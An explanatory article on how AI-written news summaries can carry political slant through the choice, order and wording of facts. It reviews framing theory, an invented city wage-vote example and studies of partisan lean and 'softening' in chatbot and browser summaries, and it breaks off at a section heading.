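# Political slant and framing in AI-written news summaries

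## How a summary can be accurate and still slanted

An AI news summary is a short text that a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it) writes from one or more news articles. Chatbots will write one on request. The browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet now have the feature built in, so a reader can get a summary without leaving the news page. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* that these tools exist to spare people the full article, which leaves readers little reason or means to notice mistakes.

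Most audits of AI news tools have looked for factual errors. Political slant is a separate problem that predates language models. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways news organisations can bias their coverage without printing anything that would fail a fact check. They choose which events to cover and how heavily, and they choose the details, background and language for each event. When a program summarises a single article, the outlet has already chosen the event, but the program has to choose details and language again, in much less space. Most research on how programs do this covers US news, so "side" will usually mean Democrats or Republicans, or the American left or right.

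### Framing

Researchers call this choice of details and language "framing," and most start from the same definition. Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, to promote a particular reading of it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact more salient by putting it early, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows.

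Entman listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy. One sentence may do several of these things, though many sentences do none, and a frame need not include all four.

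Entman thought that what a news story leaves out could matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he wrote, American coverage of Iraq offered two remedies, either war soon or sanctions now with war probably later. Reporters gave facts and arguments for each, which was balanced by ordinary standards. But the coverage didn't present negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, so it was hardly debated. Entman complained that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting, scatter some opposing facts through a story, and still leave most readers with a single interpretation.

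Not all framing is political. A flood report that focuses on the rescue crews has a frame, but that frame doesn't help any political party. *Connecting the Dots in News Analysis* (2023), a survey of research on media bias, treats framing and political bias as different phenomena but notes that computer scientists have often tried to tackle them together. From here on, "slant" means framing that consistently favours one political side.

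Psychologists also use "framing" in a narrower sense, which causes much confusion. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the outcomes were identical.

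Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this an equivalency framing effect and separates it from emphasis framing, where a speaker stresses different considerations that may all be true and relevant. A story about a Ku Klux Klan rally can focus on free speech or public safety. A story about more spending on the poor can focus on giving people a chance to get ahead or on higher taxes. Unlike equivalent wordings of one fact, these frames give different information, so a person who hears only about the taxes has missed the possible benefit to the poor.

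The line between the two kinds is not perfectly sharp. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a policy that can be described as supported by two-thirds of voters or opposed by one-third. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but a speaker's choice between them gives the listener a clue to what the speaker thinks of the policy. The distinction is still useful for summaries, because a writer can replace lopsided wording without losing anything, but has to leave facts out when there is room for only three, however carefully those three are worded.

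### Loaded words and chosen facts

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) presents BASIL, a dataset of real news articles that similarly separates two kinds of bias. It covers 100 events from 2010 to 2019, with one article on each from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators who did not know which outlet had published an article marked every stretch of text that tended to sway a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story.

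Lexical bias comes from word choice. Fox News described Paul Ryan as standing his ground against a "barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions", and an editor could tone that down without changing the meaning. Informational bias comes from including tangential, speculative or background facts that sway the reader's opinion of someone. When Democratic presidential candidates demanded the release of the Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox News added that several of them were using petitions to gather new supporters and their email addresses. That detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning, but here it makes the candidates look like opportunists, however it is worded.

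The annotators marked 1,727 passages, of which 1,249 (72.3%) showed informational bias. Nearly half of those were in quotations, where the reporter can let someone else make the point. Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, while informational bias appeared throughout.

These counts rest on judgement calls. Two annotators working on the same articles often marked different passages before they discussed them. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. They had particular trouble telling relevant background from a biasing aside, so they checked the other two outlets and treated a fact as probably relevant if either had included it. The counts also cover only three American outlets. Still, the direction of the result is easy to believe, because reporters know to avoid loaded words and have no comparable rule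 about which true facts to include. Language models write in a flat, impersonal style, so their slant probably lies even more in the choice of facts.

### How the summaries are made

The simplest summarisers are extractive, meaning they score every sentence in the source article and copy out the best few. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) compared four systems, including PreSumm, which works this way. The journalist wrote all the wording in an extractive summary, and the system only chooses which sentences to keep. If it draws heavily on the top of the article, it will also pick up a disproportionate share of the loaded language, since Fan and colleagues found most of that language there.

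Abstractive systems write new sentences. The generation before today's chatbots, such as BART and Pegasus, learned to summarize from articles paired with summaries. The versions in Zhou and Tan's comparison were trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* stories from 2007 to 2015. Such systems pick up the habits of the people who wrote the summaries, including how they chose what to mention.

Most people now get AI news summaries from a general-purpose model. A user or their browser gives the model an article and asks for a summary. The model then writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the article, the instruction and the words already written. It can select the facts, order them and word them in a single pass, which makes it hard to tell afterwards where a slant came in. The model's tendencies come from its original training text and from later training on people's preferences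 between answers.

The instruction given to a model can itself be political. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for "faithful", centrist, left and right summaries. An instruction that doesn't mention viewpoint produces a default summary, which is what people get from a browser's summary button.

All three methods require finding the most important information in the article. Zhou and Tan note that this closely resembles framing by news outlets. When an article covers a contested policy, the two sides rarely agree on which information is most important, since that is a large part of their dispute.

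### One vote, eight facts

In an invented example, the council of a city called Ashby votes 7–4 to raise the local minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. A news article reports the vote, which any summary has to mention, and eight other facts. All eight are true, and four help supporters of the increase while four help opponents.

| Helpful to supporters | Helpful to opponents |
|---|---|
| 31,000 workers will get a raise | The city's budget office forecasts a loss of 1,200 of the city's 240,000 jobs within three years |
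| Rents have risen 24% since the minimum wage last went up | A packaging plant with 140 workers plans to move outside the city limits |
| Restaurant employment grew in a neighbouring city after a similar increase | 38% of small businesses in a survey expect to raise prices |
| 64% of residents in a poll favour the increase | The council rejected an exemption for firms with fewer than ten workers |

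If a news story contains eight facts and the summary has room for three, there are (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 ways to choose them. Each set of three can go in six orders, which makes 336 possible summaries even if the wording of each fact stays the same.

Each of the 56 sets has three facts, so none splits evenly between the two sides. Four contain only supporters' facts, and 24 contain two supporters' facts and one from the opponents. The other 28 favour the opponents in the same proportions. Every possible summary therefore leans one way by simple count, so we can't infer anything about the summariser from one summary, though we might from a long run of them. If a program chose facts at random for 100 articles built like this one, about 50 of its summaries would lean towards the supporters, and there would be only about a 3% chance of 60 or more doing so.

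The order of the facts adds to the slant more often than it offsets it. In 240 of the 336 summaries, the first fact comes from the same side as most of the facts. Adding a fourth fact would help, because 36 of the 70 possible sets of four are evenly split, but one side would still go first.

Counting like this treats all facts as equal, which Entman criticised in researchers who tally positive and negative statements. In Ashby, 31,000 raises and 1,200 lost jobs are different kinds of things, and the council was voting on roughly how to weigh one against the other.

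Here are two summaries that a reader might get. The first is friendlier to the supporters:

> The Ashby city council voted 7–4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour. The increase means bigger paychecks for 31,000 workers. Rents have climbed 24% since the minimum last went up. The city's budget office forecasts a loss of 0.5% of jobs within three years.

The second is friendlier to the opponents:

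> The Ashby city council voted 7–4 to make employers pay at least $18 an hour, up from $15. The mandate will destroy 1,200 jobs within three years, the city's own budget office forecasts. A packaging plant with 140 workers plans to move outside the city limits. Some 31,000 workers will get a raise.

Both summaries report the vote correctly and include the main benefit and the main cost. A reader can see where the difference comes from by restating the first in plain words (31,000 workers will get a raise; rents have risen 24% since the minimum wage last went up; the budget office forecasts a loss of 1,200 jobs) and then making one change at a time until it becomes the second.

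Swapping the first and last of the three facts changes the lead, and the vote becomes a story about jobs with the raise as an afterthought, even though the wording is the same. The sentence on rents, which read as the reason workers needed a raise, now follows the job losses and reads as more bad news about living in Ashby. Order alone can have a large effect. Druckman cites an old survey in which 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters into the country, but 73% would if the interviewer had first asked about American reporters in Russia.

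A summary can also be slanted by what it omits. Suppose the next version leaves out the rent figure and includes the packaging plant. The facts go from two to one in the supporters' favour to two to one against them. The bigger change is in what Entman would call the problem. With the rent figure, the problem is that pay has fallen behind the cost of living, the cause is a minimum wage that has not risen, and the remedy is the vote. Without it, the problem is lost jobs and the cause is the vote, so the obvious remedy is to reverse it.

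Both summaries also omit that restaurant employment grew in the neighbouring city after a similar increase. This is the only fact in the article that would help a reader judge how far to trust the budget office's forecast. Leaving it out helps the opponents, even in the summary that otherwise favours the supporters. A reader who compared the summaries only with each other would not notice the omission.

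**The wording.** The second summary changes "raise the minimum wage" to "make employers pay", calls the increase a "mandate", and says the policy will "destroy" jobs. It also calls the budget office "the city's own", which hints at an admission. These words add a moral judgement that the plain version did not have. The first summary uses loaded wording too. "Bigger paychecks" is warmer than "a raise", and 0.5% of jobs sounds like much less than 1,200 jobs, though the two forecasts are the same in a city with 240,000 jobs. Choosing between two equivalent figures in this way is equivalence framing. Brugman also counts changes of scale as equivalence framing, which would include an opponent writing that Ashby will lose more than a job a day for three years.

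Wording is the easiest of the three to fix. An editor could put the second summary into plain English in a minute, but it would still open with the job losses and give no reason for the vote.

### Why the usual scores miss it

Check the two Ashby summaries for accuracy and they should come out level, or very nearly. Xia and colleagues use a typical method. A language model splits the summary into sentences that make sense by themselves, then labels each one as supported by the source article, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it. The accuracy score is

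accuracy = supported sentences / all sentences.

When worded plainly, all 336 summaries score 100%. The formula does not include the order of the facts. It also does not count omissions, because a fact left out gives the labelling model no sentence to label. Loaded wording might lower the score, since a strict judge could mark "destroy" as an error, and Xia and colleagues found that many errors came from imprecise rephrasing. But such a judge would penalise a clumsy paraphrase as readily as a partisan one, so the score would still not show which side the summary helped.

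The same study covers 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets and measures political leaning separately from accuracy. Summaries from Microsoft Edge were almost equally accurate whether the article came from a left-leaning outlet (88.5%), a centrist one (88.4%) or a right-leaning one (88.0%). Yet the summary had a weaker political leaning than its source for 53% of the right-leaning articles and only 34% of the left-leaning ones. The accuracy figures don't reveal this gap, which may have an innocent explanation.

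Word-overlap scores do no better. The best known, ROUGE, compares a machine's summary with a human-written reference summary. In its simplest form, it measures the share of the reference's words that also appear in the machine's summary. Reordering the summary's sentences doesn't change that share. If the reference for the Ashby article has one sentence on the 31,000 raises and one of equal length on the 1,200 job losses, a summary that keeps only the raises will score about the same as one that keeps only the job losses. If the person who wrote the reference leaned one way, a machine summary that leans the same way will score best. Zhou and Tan therefore argue that such scores can do little to assess a summary's quality, including its political bias.

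Some evaluators also score coverage, or how much of the important content the summary includes. Each of the 336 Ashby summaries covers three of the eight facts, so a coverage score could distinguish between them only if the evaluator decided in advance which facts matter more.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, found real cases of this problem in summaries of BBC articles. In one, a human writer reported that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that a "growing scandal" had hit the country over meat products "that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi treat both summaries as compatible with the facts, which is generous to the model's version, since it doesn't specify the animals. They argue that the word "scandal" shapes how readers interpret the news, and that the standard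 measures of factuality, coherence and coverage are not designed to detect this. This example is framing without slant because no party gains from a meat scandal, but the same kind of shift in a story about a wage vote or a border bill could easily favour one party.

Researchers disagree about how this room for choice affects AI summaries. Some find that the summaries favour one party. Others find that they move political news towards the centre, whichever side it started on. Still others attribute the slant mostly to the source article and to shortening it. These views differ on what a fair summary should preserve, whether anyone can measure slant reliably, whether slanted summaries change readers' opinions, and whether training or prompting can reduce the slant.

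## The view that AI summaries favour one party

Many American conservatives think that AI systems favour Democrats. Vice President JD Vance said in a speech in Alabama in December 2026 that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers, according to Molloy (2026). Molloy rejects the charge in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*. Critics have also told Fox News that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude give information a liberal slant, rely on left-leaning news sources and silence opposing views.

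Most of these complaints are about chatbots' answers, but the argument is arguably stronger for summaries. Its proponents argue, roughly, that the people who build the models are more liberal than the country, as are the newspapers and universities whose writing the models learn from, so the models rank facts as a liberal editor would. Given the article on the Ashby wage vote, they say, a model will present the 31,000 raises as the news and leave out the packaging plant as a detail, even though nobody told it to help Democrats and every sentence it writes is true. They add that people who click a summary button think they are getting the article, whereas people who ask a chatbot for its opinion of the minimum wage know they are getting an opinion.

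On this view, even a small lean matters, because millions of people read the summaries and the lean always favours the same party. Such a lean would also break the companies' own rules. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

The claim is about default summaries, so they would provide the best evidence. Two early studies looked for evidence in such summaries, using models that are now old.

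### Swapping Trump's name for another president's

Zhou and Tan collected news articles from 2020 and 2021. Of these, 157,648 mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced the politician's name throughout each article with another president's, then gave both versions to the same summariser. Only the name differed, so any difference between the summaries had to come from it.

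The test covered one extractive system, PreSumm, and three abstractive ones, Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet. The abstractive systems tended to name Trump less often than they named other presidents in the same story. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the president was Trump, which made his government's actions seem more like his own. Most of the systems kept calling Biden "Vice President", even in summaries of articles from 2021, when he was president.

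Zhou and Tan use "bias" to mean only a significant difference in how the summaries represent a person. A conservative might see the summaries as an attempt to keep Trump out of the news, but Zhou and Tan explicitly refuse to call them "anti-Trump/anti-conservative".

Their own results support that caution. The summaries also used the president's name more often when Trump's name was replaced with that of George W. Bush, a fellow Republican. BART and ProphetNet even named Bush more often than Biden. The systems seem to have treated Trump differently as an individual, regardless of his party. It also isn't clear that being named less hurts a politician. Articles about impeachment were among those whose summaries changed most when Trump's name was replaced, and a president probably wouldn't want to be more prominent in those.

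Another, more mundane explanation is the systems' training data, which was news from 2007 to 2015. During those years Bush and then Obama was president, Biden was vice president for most of the time, and Trump had never held office. A system trained on that news might well treat "Obama" or "Bush" as the important name in a political story.

The experiment is still the cleanest in this literature and would be easy to repeat on current models. But it tests how a summariser treats politicians, and much slanted coverage is about policies. The Ashby article, for example, doesn't name a president.

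### Comparing the default with partisan versions

In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) used Google News to collect 20,344 articles, published from 2019 to 2024, on five US policy issues: abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models summarised each article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one. Three of the models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) were small even by 2024 standards, and the fourth was Google's PaLM-2.

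If the default summaries are neutral, they should differ as much from the Democratic versions as from the Republican ones. To measure the difference, Vijay and colleagues trained classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into groups. One classifier had to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones, and another had to tell default summaries from pro-Republican ones. A classifier that guessed would be right half the time, so an accuracy near 50% means that the two kinds of summary are hard to tell apart. The polarization index is the gap between the two accuracies:

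P = diff(Democrat, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Here diff is a classifier's accuracy, and "neutral" means the default summary. If P is negative, the default summary is harder to tell apart from the Democratic version, which Vijay and colleagues count as a Democratic bias.

On abortion, for example, the highest accuracies were 66.83% for the Democratic versions and 69.21% for the Republican ones. That gives P = 66.83 − 69.21 = −2.38, which matches the result for PaLM-2 apart from rounding. The lowest accuracies were 52.30% and 53.26%, which gives −0.96, the result for Vicuna. These are all the values that Vijay and colleagues report, in percentage points:

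| Issue | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −4.30 | −3.51 | −2.39 | −0.96 |
| Guns | −5.21 | −1.14 | −9.49 | +1.33 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −2.83 | −4.14 | +0.75 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −2.95 | −0.89 | −0.79 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.98 | −1.87 | −2.83 | −0.53 |
| Average | −4.86 | −2.46 | −3.95 | −0.04 |

Eighteen of the twenty results for single issues are negative. The most extreme are PaLM-2's −9.49 on guns and LLaMA's −6.14 on healthcare. The −9.49 means that a classifier was 9.49 percentage points more accurate at telling PaLM-2's default gun summaries from the Republican versions than at telling them from the Democratic ones.

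### Two explanations for the same number

However, P can be negative even when the default is balanced, if the model exaggerates the slant in its pro-Republican summaries. In Ashby, a pro-Democratic summary might add only a warm phrase about bigger paychecks, while the pro-Republican one angrily attacks job-killing mandates and big government. A classifier would find the pro-Republican summary easier to identify, whatever the default's slant.

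To illustrate the problem with made-up numbers, suppose each summary has a score, negative for the Democratic side and positive for the Republican side. Suppose also that a classifier is right 60% of the time when two kinds of summary are two units apart, and 70% when they are four units apart.

| | Democratic version | Default | Republican version | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted default | −3 | −1 | +3 | 60 − 70 = −10 |
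| Exaggerated Republican version | −2 | 0 | +4 | 60 − 70 = −10 |

In the top row, the model plays both parties equally strongly and its default leans Democratic. In the bottom row, the default is exactly in the middle. The index is the same because it depends only on the distances between summaries, which are two and four in both rows.

The words that Vijay and colleagues found most typical of each party make it plausible that the measured slant is exaggerated. On immigration, the Democratic list is "advocate", "comprehensive", "reform", "measure" and "call", most of which could appear in any dry report from Congress. The Republican list includes "security", "fence" and "secure", which sound more like the language of a rally.

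Non-political differences between the summaries might also affect the classifiers. LLaMA's default summaries averaged 155 words, its Democratic ones 164 and its Republican ones 169, so length alone might have helped the classifiers identify the Republican versions. Vicuna's three kinds of summary all averaged about 139 words, and its average index was almost zero. PaLM-2 doesn't fit this pattern, because its Democratic summaries differed more in length from the default than its Republican ones did, but its index was still strongly negative.

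The index also never compares a summary with its source article. If the Google News articles already leaned left, a faithful default summary would lean left too.

Vijay and colleagues could reply that the index doesn't automatically produce a Democratic result, since Vicuna averaged −0.04 on the same articles, and that the Republican versions can't have been wild caricatures. Averaged over models, the classifiers distinguished those versions from the default summaries with only 58% accuracy, against 55% for the Democratic versions. This is a good answer to the crude form of the objection, but a slight exaggeration would be enough to produce a three-point gap. Accuracies so close to chance (50%) also suggest that the small models often wrote much the same summary whatever the instruction.

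A bolder reply would be that the exaggeration is itself the bias. On this view, if a model's Democratic version reads like ordinary news and its Republican version reads like a list of slogans, the model has learned to treat Democratic language as normal. Many conservatives would say this was their complaint all along. But this claim differs from the one in the paper's title. A model can be bad at imitating Republicans and still write balanced summaries by default, and a reader who only clicks the summary button will never see the imitation.

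A researcher could separate the two explanations by scoring all three versions on one scale. Kennedy and colleagues did this with newer models and a single fixed judge, and found a general shift towards centrist framing, though that result depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Comparing the default with real coverage

Researchers can also avoid the problem by using real partisan journalism instead of a model's imitation of it. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports on political events from centrist outlets. They then measured whether each summary was more similar to a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet's article on the same event.

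Most summaries were about equally similar to both parties. GPT leaned slightly left compared with the other models and Gemini leaned right, but the gap between them was only 0.005 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did not differ significantly from one another.

This counts against the view that AI summaries favour Democrats, but it isn't decisive. The similarity score comes from a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, and most of a news report's meaning is the event it describes. The two Ashby summaries would probably score as very similar because both cover the same vote, the same 31,000 workers and the same forecast. The score could therefore miss much of the slant that comes from choosing and ordering facts. The models were also instructed to be neutral, whereas a true default summary is written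 without that instruction.

The direction of any lean also seems to depend on the model. When researchers gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles to combine, the summaries from small Qwen2.5 models leaned left and those from Llama-3 models leaned right, according to *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026).

### Articles that models write themselves

Much of the recent evidence for a left-wing lean comes from tasks other than summarising. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten short interview statements from invented people. Between one and nine of the statements were left-wing, and the rest were right-wing. The model was told to quote at least one person and not to distort what anyone had said.

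Before this, Yoo and Shin had shown the models pairs of opposing statements and made them choose one. Six of the seven preferred the left-wing statement, and GPT-4o did so 98% of the time. The articles were less lopsided. Because the mixes of opinion were symmetrical, a model with no leaning should have written as many left-wing articles as right-wing ones. GPT-3.5 wrote 798 left-leaning, 580 right-leaning and 172 neutral articles. A version of DeepSeek-R1 leaned left in 62% of its articles. But GPT-4o, which had almost always chosen the left-wing statement, leaned right in 47% of its articles.

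Yoo and Shin also checked what models wrote when their source statements were mostly left-wing or mostly right-wing. DeepSeek-R1 wrote left-leaning articles from mostly right-wing statements 25 percentage points more often than it wrote right-leaning articles from mostly left-wing ones. GPT-3.5 and one of the Mistral models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. For GPT-4o the gap was about zero.

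Every model reversed the speaker's position in between 33% and 38% of the quotations, so that a supporter of one side appeared to support the other. In DeepSeek-R1's summaries, 67% of these reversals made a right-wing speaker appear left-wing. GPT-4o's split was close to even, at 52%.

A news summary that reversed a quotation would be dangerous, and the risk is more worrying because Fan and colleagues found that nearly half of informational bias occurs in quotations. But this is a separate problem from slant in an accurate summary, because a reversed quotation is a factual error that an ordinary accuracy check should catch.

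Yoo and Shin told each model that it was "a journalist not obligated to maintain neutrality" and could take any position it liked. These instructions are a reasonable way to find out which positions a model favours when free to choose. They also help to explain why only 11% of articles were neutral when the opinions were evenly split, which would be shockingly low for summaries. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) similarly reports that models preferred Democratic positions in political articles they had written themselves.

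### Answers to political questions

In mid-2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder reported the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

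These numbers depend heavily on how the *Post* asked. It told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a 9th-grade level, and referred to the answer as an "essay". A critique, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, repeated the test on two of the models and removed these conditions one after another. It then dropped questions that don't really divide the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. It kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-wing one.

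| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported it | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some of the lean remained without the fringe questions. The critique also had two newer models score the answers for preference, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-centre answers were moderate, and only 10.5% of its answers took a solidly left-wing position overall.

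Some of this depends on where one puts the centre. The *Post* counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-wing, which it is in the United States. As the critique points out, conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept government-run or government-funded healthcare, and the companies sell the same models there.

The critique's objection to the 30-word limit is that hardly anyone talks to a chatbot that way. But the limit's effect may be the most relevant finding for summaries, because browser summaries are short by design and GPT-5.5 became more one-sided when its answers had to be shorter.

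### From opinions to summaries

Even so, the opinions a model expresses are weak evidence about whether its summaries are slanted. A chatbot asked about the death penalty has to supply the arguments itself, but when it summarises an article on the subject, the arguments are already there and it only has to select and phrase them. A model that reliably argues against executions could still summarise a prosecutor's case for one fairly, just as a journalist can report fairly on a candidate they would never vote for.

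Yoo and Shin's results suggest that a model leans much less when it has material to work from. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time, but 47% of the articles it wrote from ten people's views were right-leaning. A full news article gives a model much more to follow than ten short statements do, and the model is usually asked only to summarise it. The lean in summaries is therefore probably smaller than the lean in answers. Some lean could remain, because the model has to select the most important facts and its political preferences may affect the selection.

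The best current evidence for the view comes from summaries produced by real browsers. Xia and colleagues found that, among politically neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. The figures were 10% and 4% on abortion, and 10% and 2% on immigration. Most neutral articles on these topics therefore received neutral summaries, but the summaries that did lean usually leaned left. The study did not ask the browsers to imitate partisans, which could have distorted the comparison, or to give opinions.

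Immigration is traditionally a Republican issue, yet the browsers toned down right-leaning articles on it more often than left-leaning ones (36% to 16%). This doesn't fit the idea that a summary simply drifts towards whichever party talks about a topic most. Abortion and gender might suggest that idea because, as Xia and colleagues note, they are usually associated with Democrats.

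## The view that AI summaries move political news toward the centre

Other researchers think that AI summaries usually have a weaker political leaning or stance than their source articles, an effect called "softening" here. On this view, summaries of a left-wing and a right-wing report of the same event sound more alike than the reports themselves.

There are good reasons to expect AI summaries to soften political slant. Chatbots write in an impersonal style, and a 150-word summary will usually leave out a columnist's jokes before it leaves out the event. Summaries also tend to report opinions indirectly, so a sarcastic attack on a wage mandate becomes "the author criticises the mandate". Models can drift towards centrist text even when someone asks for a partisan version, which is consistent with Kennedy and colleagues' findings. If one newspaper celebrated the Ashby wage vote and another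 mourned it, a summariser might turn both reports into the same neutral paragraph about a 7–4 vote.

AI summaries could move political news toward the centre and still favour Democrats, because a program could soften both sides but one more than the other. The browser audit by Xia and colleagues is relevant to both claims.

### How the audit worked

In most earlier tests, researchers gave a chatbot the text of an article and an instruction they had written. Xia and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary users get. Their script opened each news page in Chrome, Edge or Comet, used the browser's default method to request a summary, saved the answer and started a new conversation for the next article. They ran it in February and March 2026, so the models behind the browsers have probably changed since.

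The researchers sorted 15 outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores news organisations from left to right. They classed MSNBC, the *New York Times*, CNN, NBC News and the *Guardian* as left-leaning, the Associated Press, Reuters, *The Hill*, *Forbes* and CBS News as centrist, and *Reason*, *The Free Press*, the *Wall Street Journal*, OANN and Fox News as right-leaning. They took 1,000 political articles from each outlet, published between January 2024 and June 2025. Dropping videos, very short items and articles that at least one browser failed to summarise left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries. Every browser summarised the same articles, so differences between browsers can't be due to the choice of articles.

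GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then rated every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left (−2) to far right (2). It also rated each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) about Democrats and, separately, about Republicans. Its instructions for the left–right scale were to judge the author's own framing and tone and to ignore the politics of anyone the author quoted.

Human annotators checked these labels by reading 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 80% of the left–right labels, 92% of the labels for stance toward Democrats and 82% of those for stance toward Republicans. Most of its disagreements were by a single step. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 79% of the left–right labels, so the model did about as well as a second person would. But if these 25 articles resembled the rest, only four or five of them leaned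 right, which is far too few to show whether GPT-5.2 treats conservative and liberal writing alike.

A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.2 labelled each text on its own, so it couldn't detect what a summary had left out of the article. Suppose a browser summarised an article that attacked the Ashby "mandate" for "destroying" jobs, and the summary used plain words but kept only the facts that help opponents. GPT-5.2 might well label that summary closer to the centre than the article, and the audit would count the change as softening. The audit is therefore better at detecting changes in tone and wording than changes in the choice of facts, where Fan and colleagues found most of the bias in ordinary news articles.

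### What the browsers softened

On average across the three browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a summary with a weaker leaning. Neutral articles got a neutral summary 94.7% of the time. Softening was common, but most partisan articles got a summary that leaned as far as the original.

| Share of articles that each browser softened | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
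|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |

The difference between the averages for left-leaning and right-leaning articles comes entirely from Edge. Chrome and Comet softened left-leaning articles slightly more often than right-leaning ones, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

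These rates leave out the neutral articles that a browser pushed to one side, but the totals include them. GPT-5.2 labelled 60.8% of the articles neutral, compared with 74.8% of Edge's summaries, 67.9% of Chrome's and 62.7% of Comet's. Comet therefore barely moved the news as a whole towards the centre. It softened about 1,080 leaning articles, but its summaries included only 261 fewer leaning texts than the originals, mainly because it gave a leaning to several hundred neutral articles.

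Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran controlled tests of chatbots, using their own prompts, for a short conference paper, *What Stays and What Goes*. According to Xia and colleagues, they also found that summarising reduced the ideological bias of news, and that the summaries differed between articles from liberal and conservative outlets. This makes it less likely that softening comes only from instructions hidden inside the browsers. The paper's title refers to selection, and Hosseinmardi's wider project, *LLM-Mediated Information Systems*, also examines which framings these systems favour and which they omit.

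The browsers softened political leanings more often than they introduced them on all 19 topics in the audit, and especially often in news about other countries. Which side they softened more depended on the topic. On abortion, they softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 29% of left-leaning ones, and on gender and diversity, 25% and 19%. They softened left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones on Israel and the Middle East (45% to 33%), guns (36% to 28%) and, by smaller margins, religion and the economy.

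The browsers shift news on abortion, gender and immigration to the left, but only 1,026 of the articles cover those topics, compared with 1,408 on the economy and 1,234 on Israel and the Middle East. Judging the browsers by the first three topics alone would exaggerate how far they shift the news to the left overall.

### Why praise for Republicans faded most

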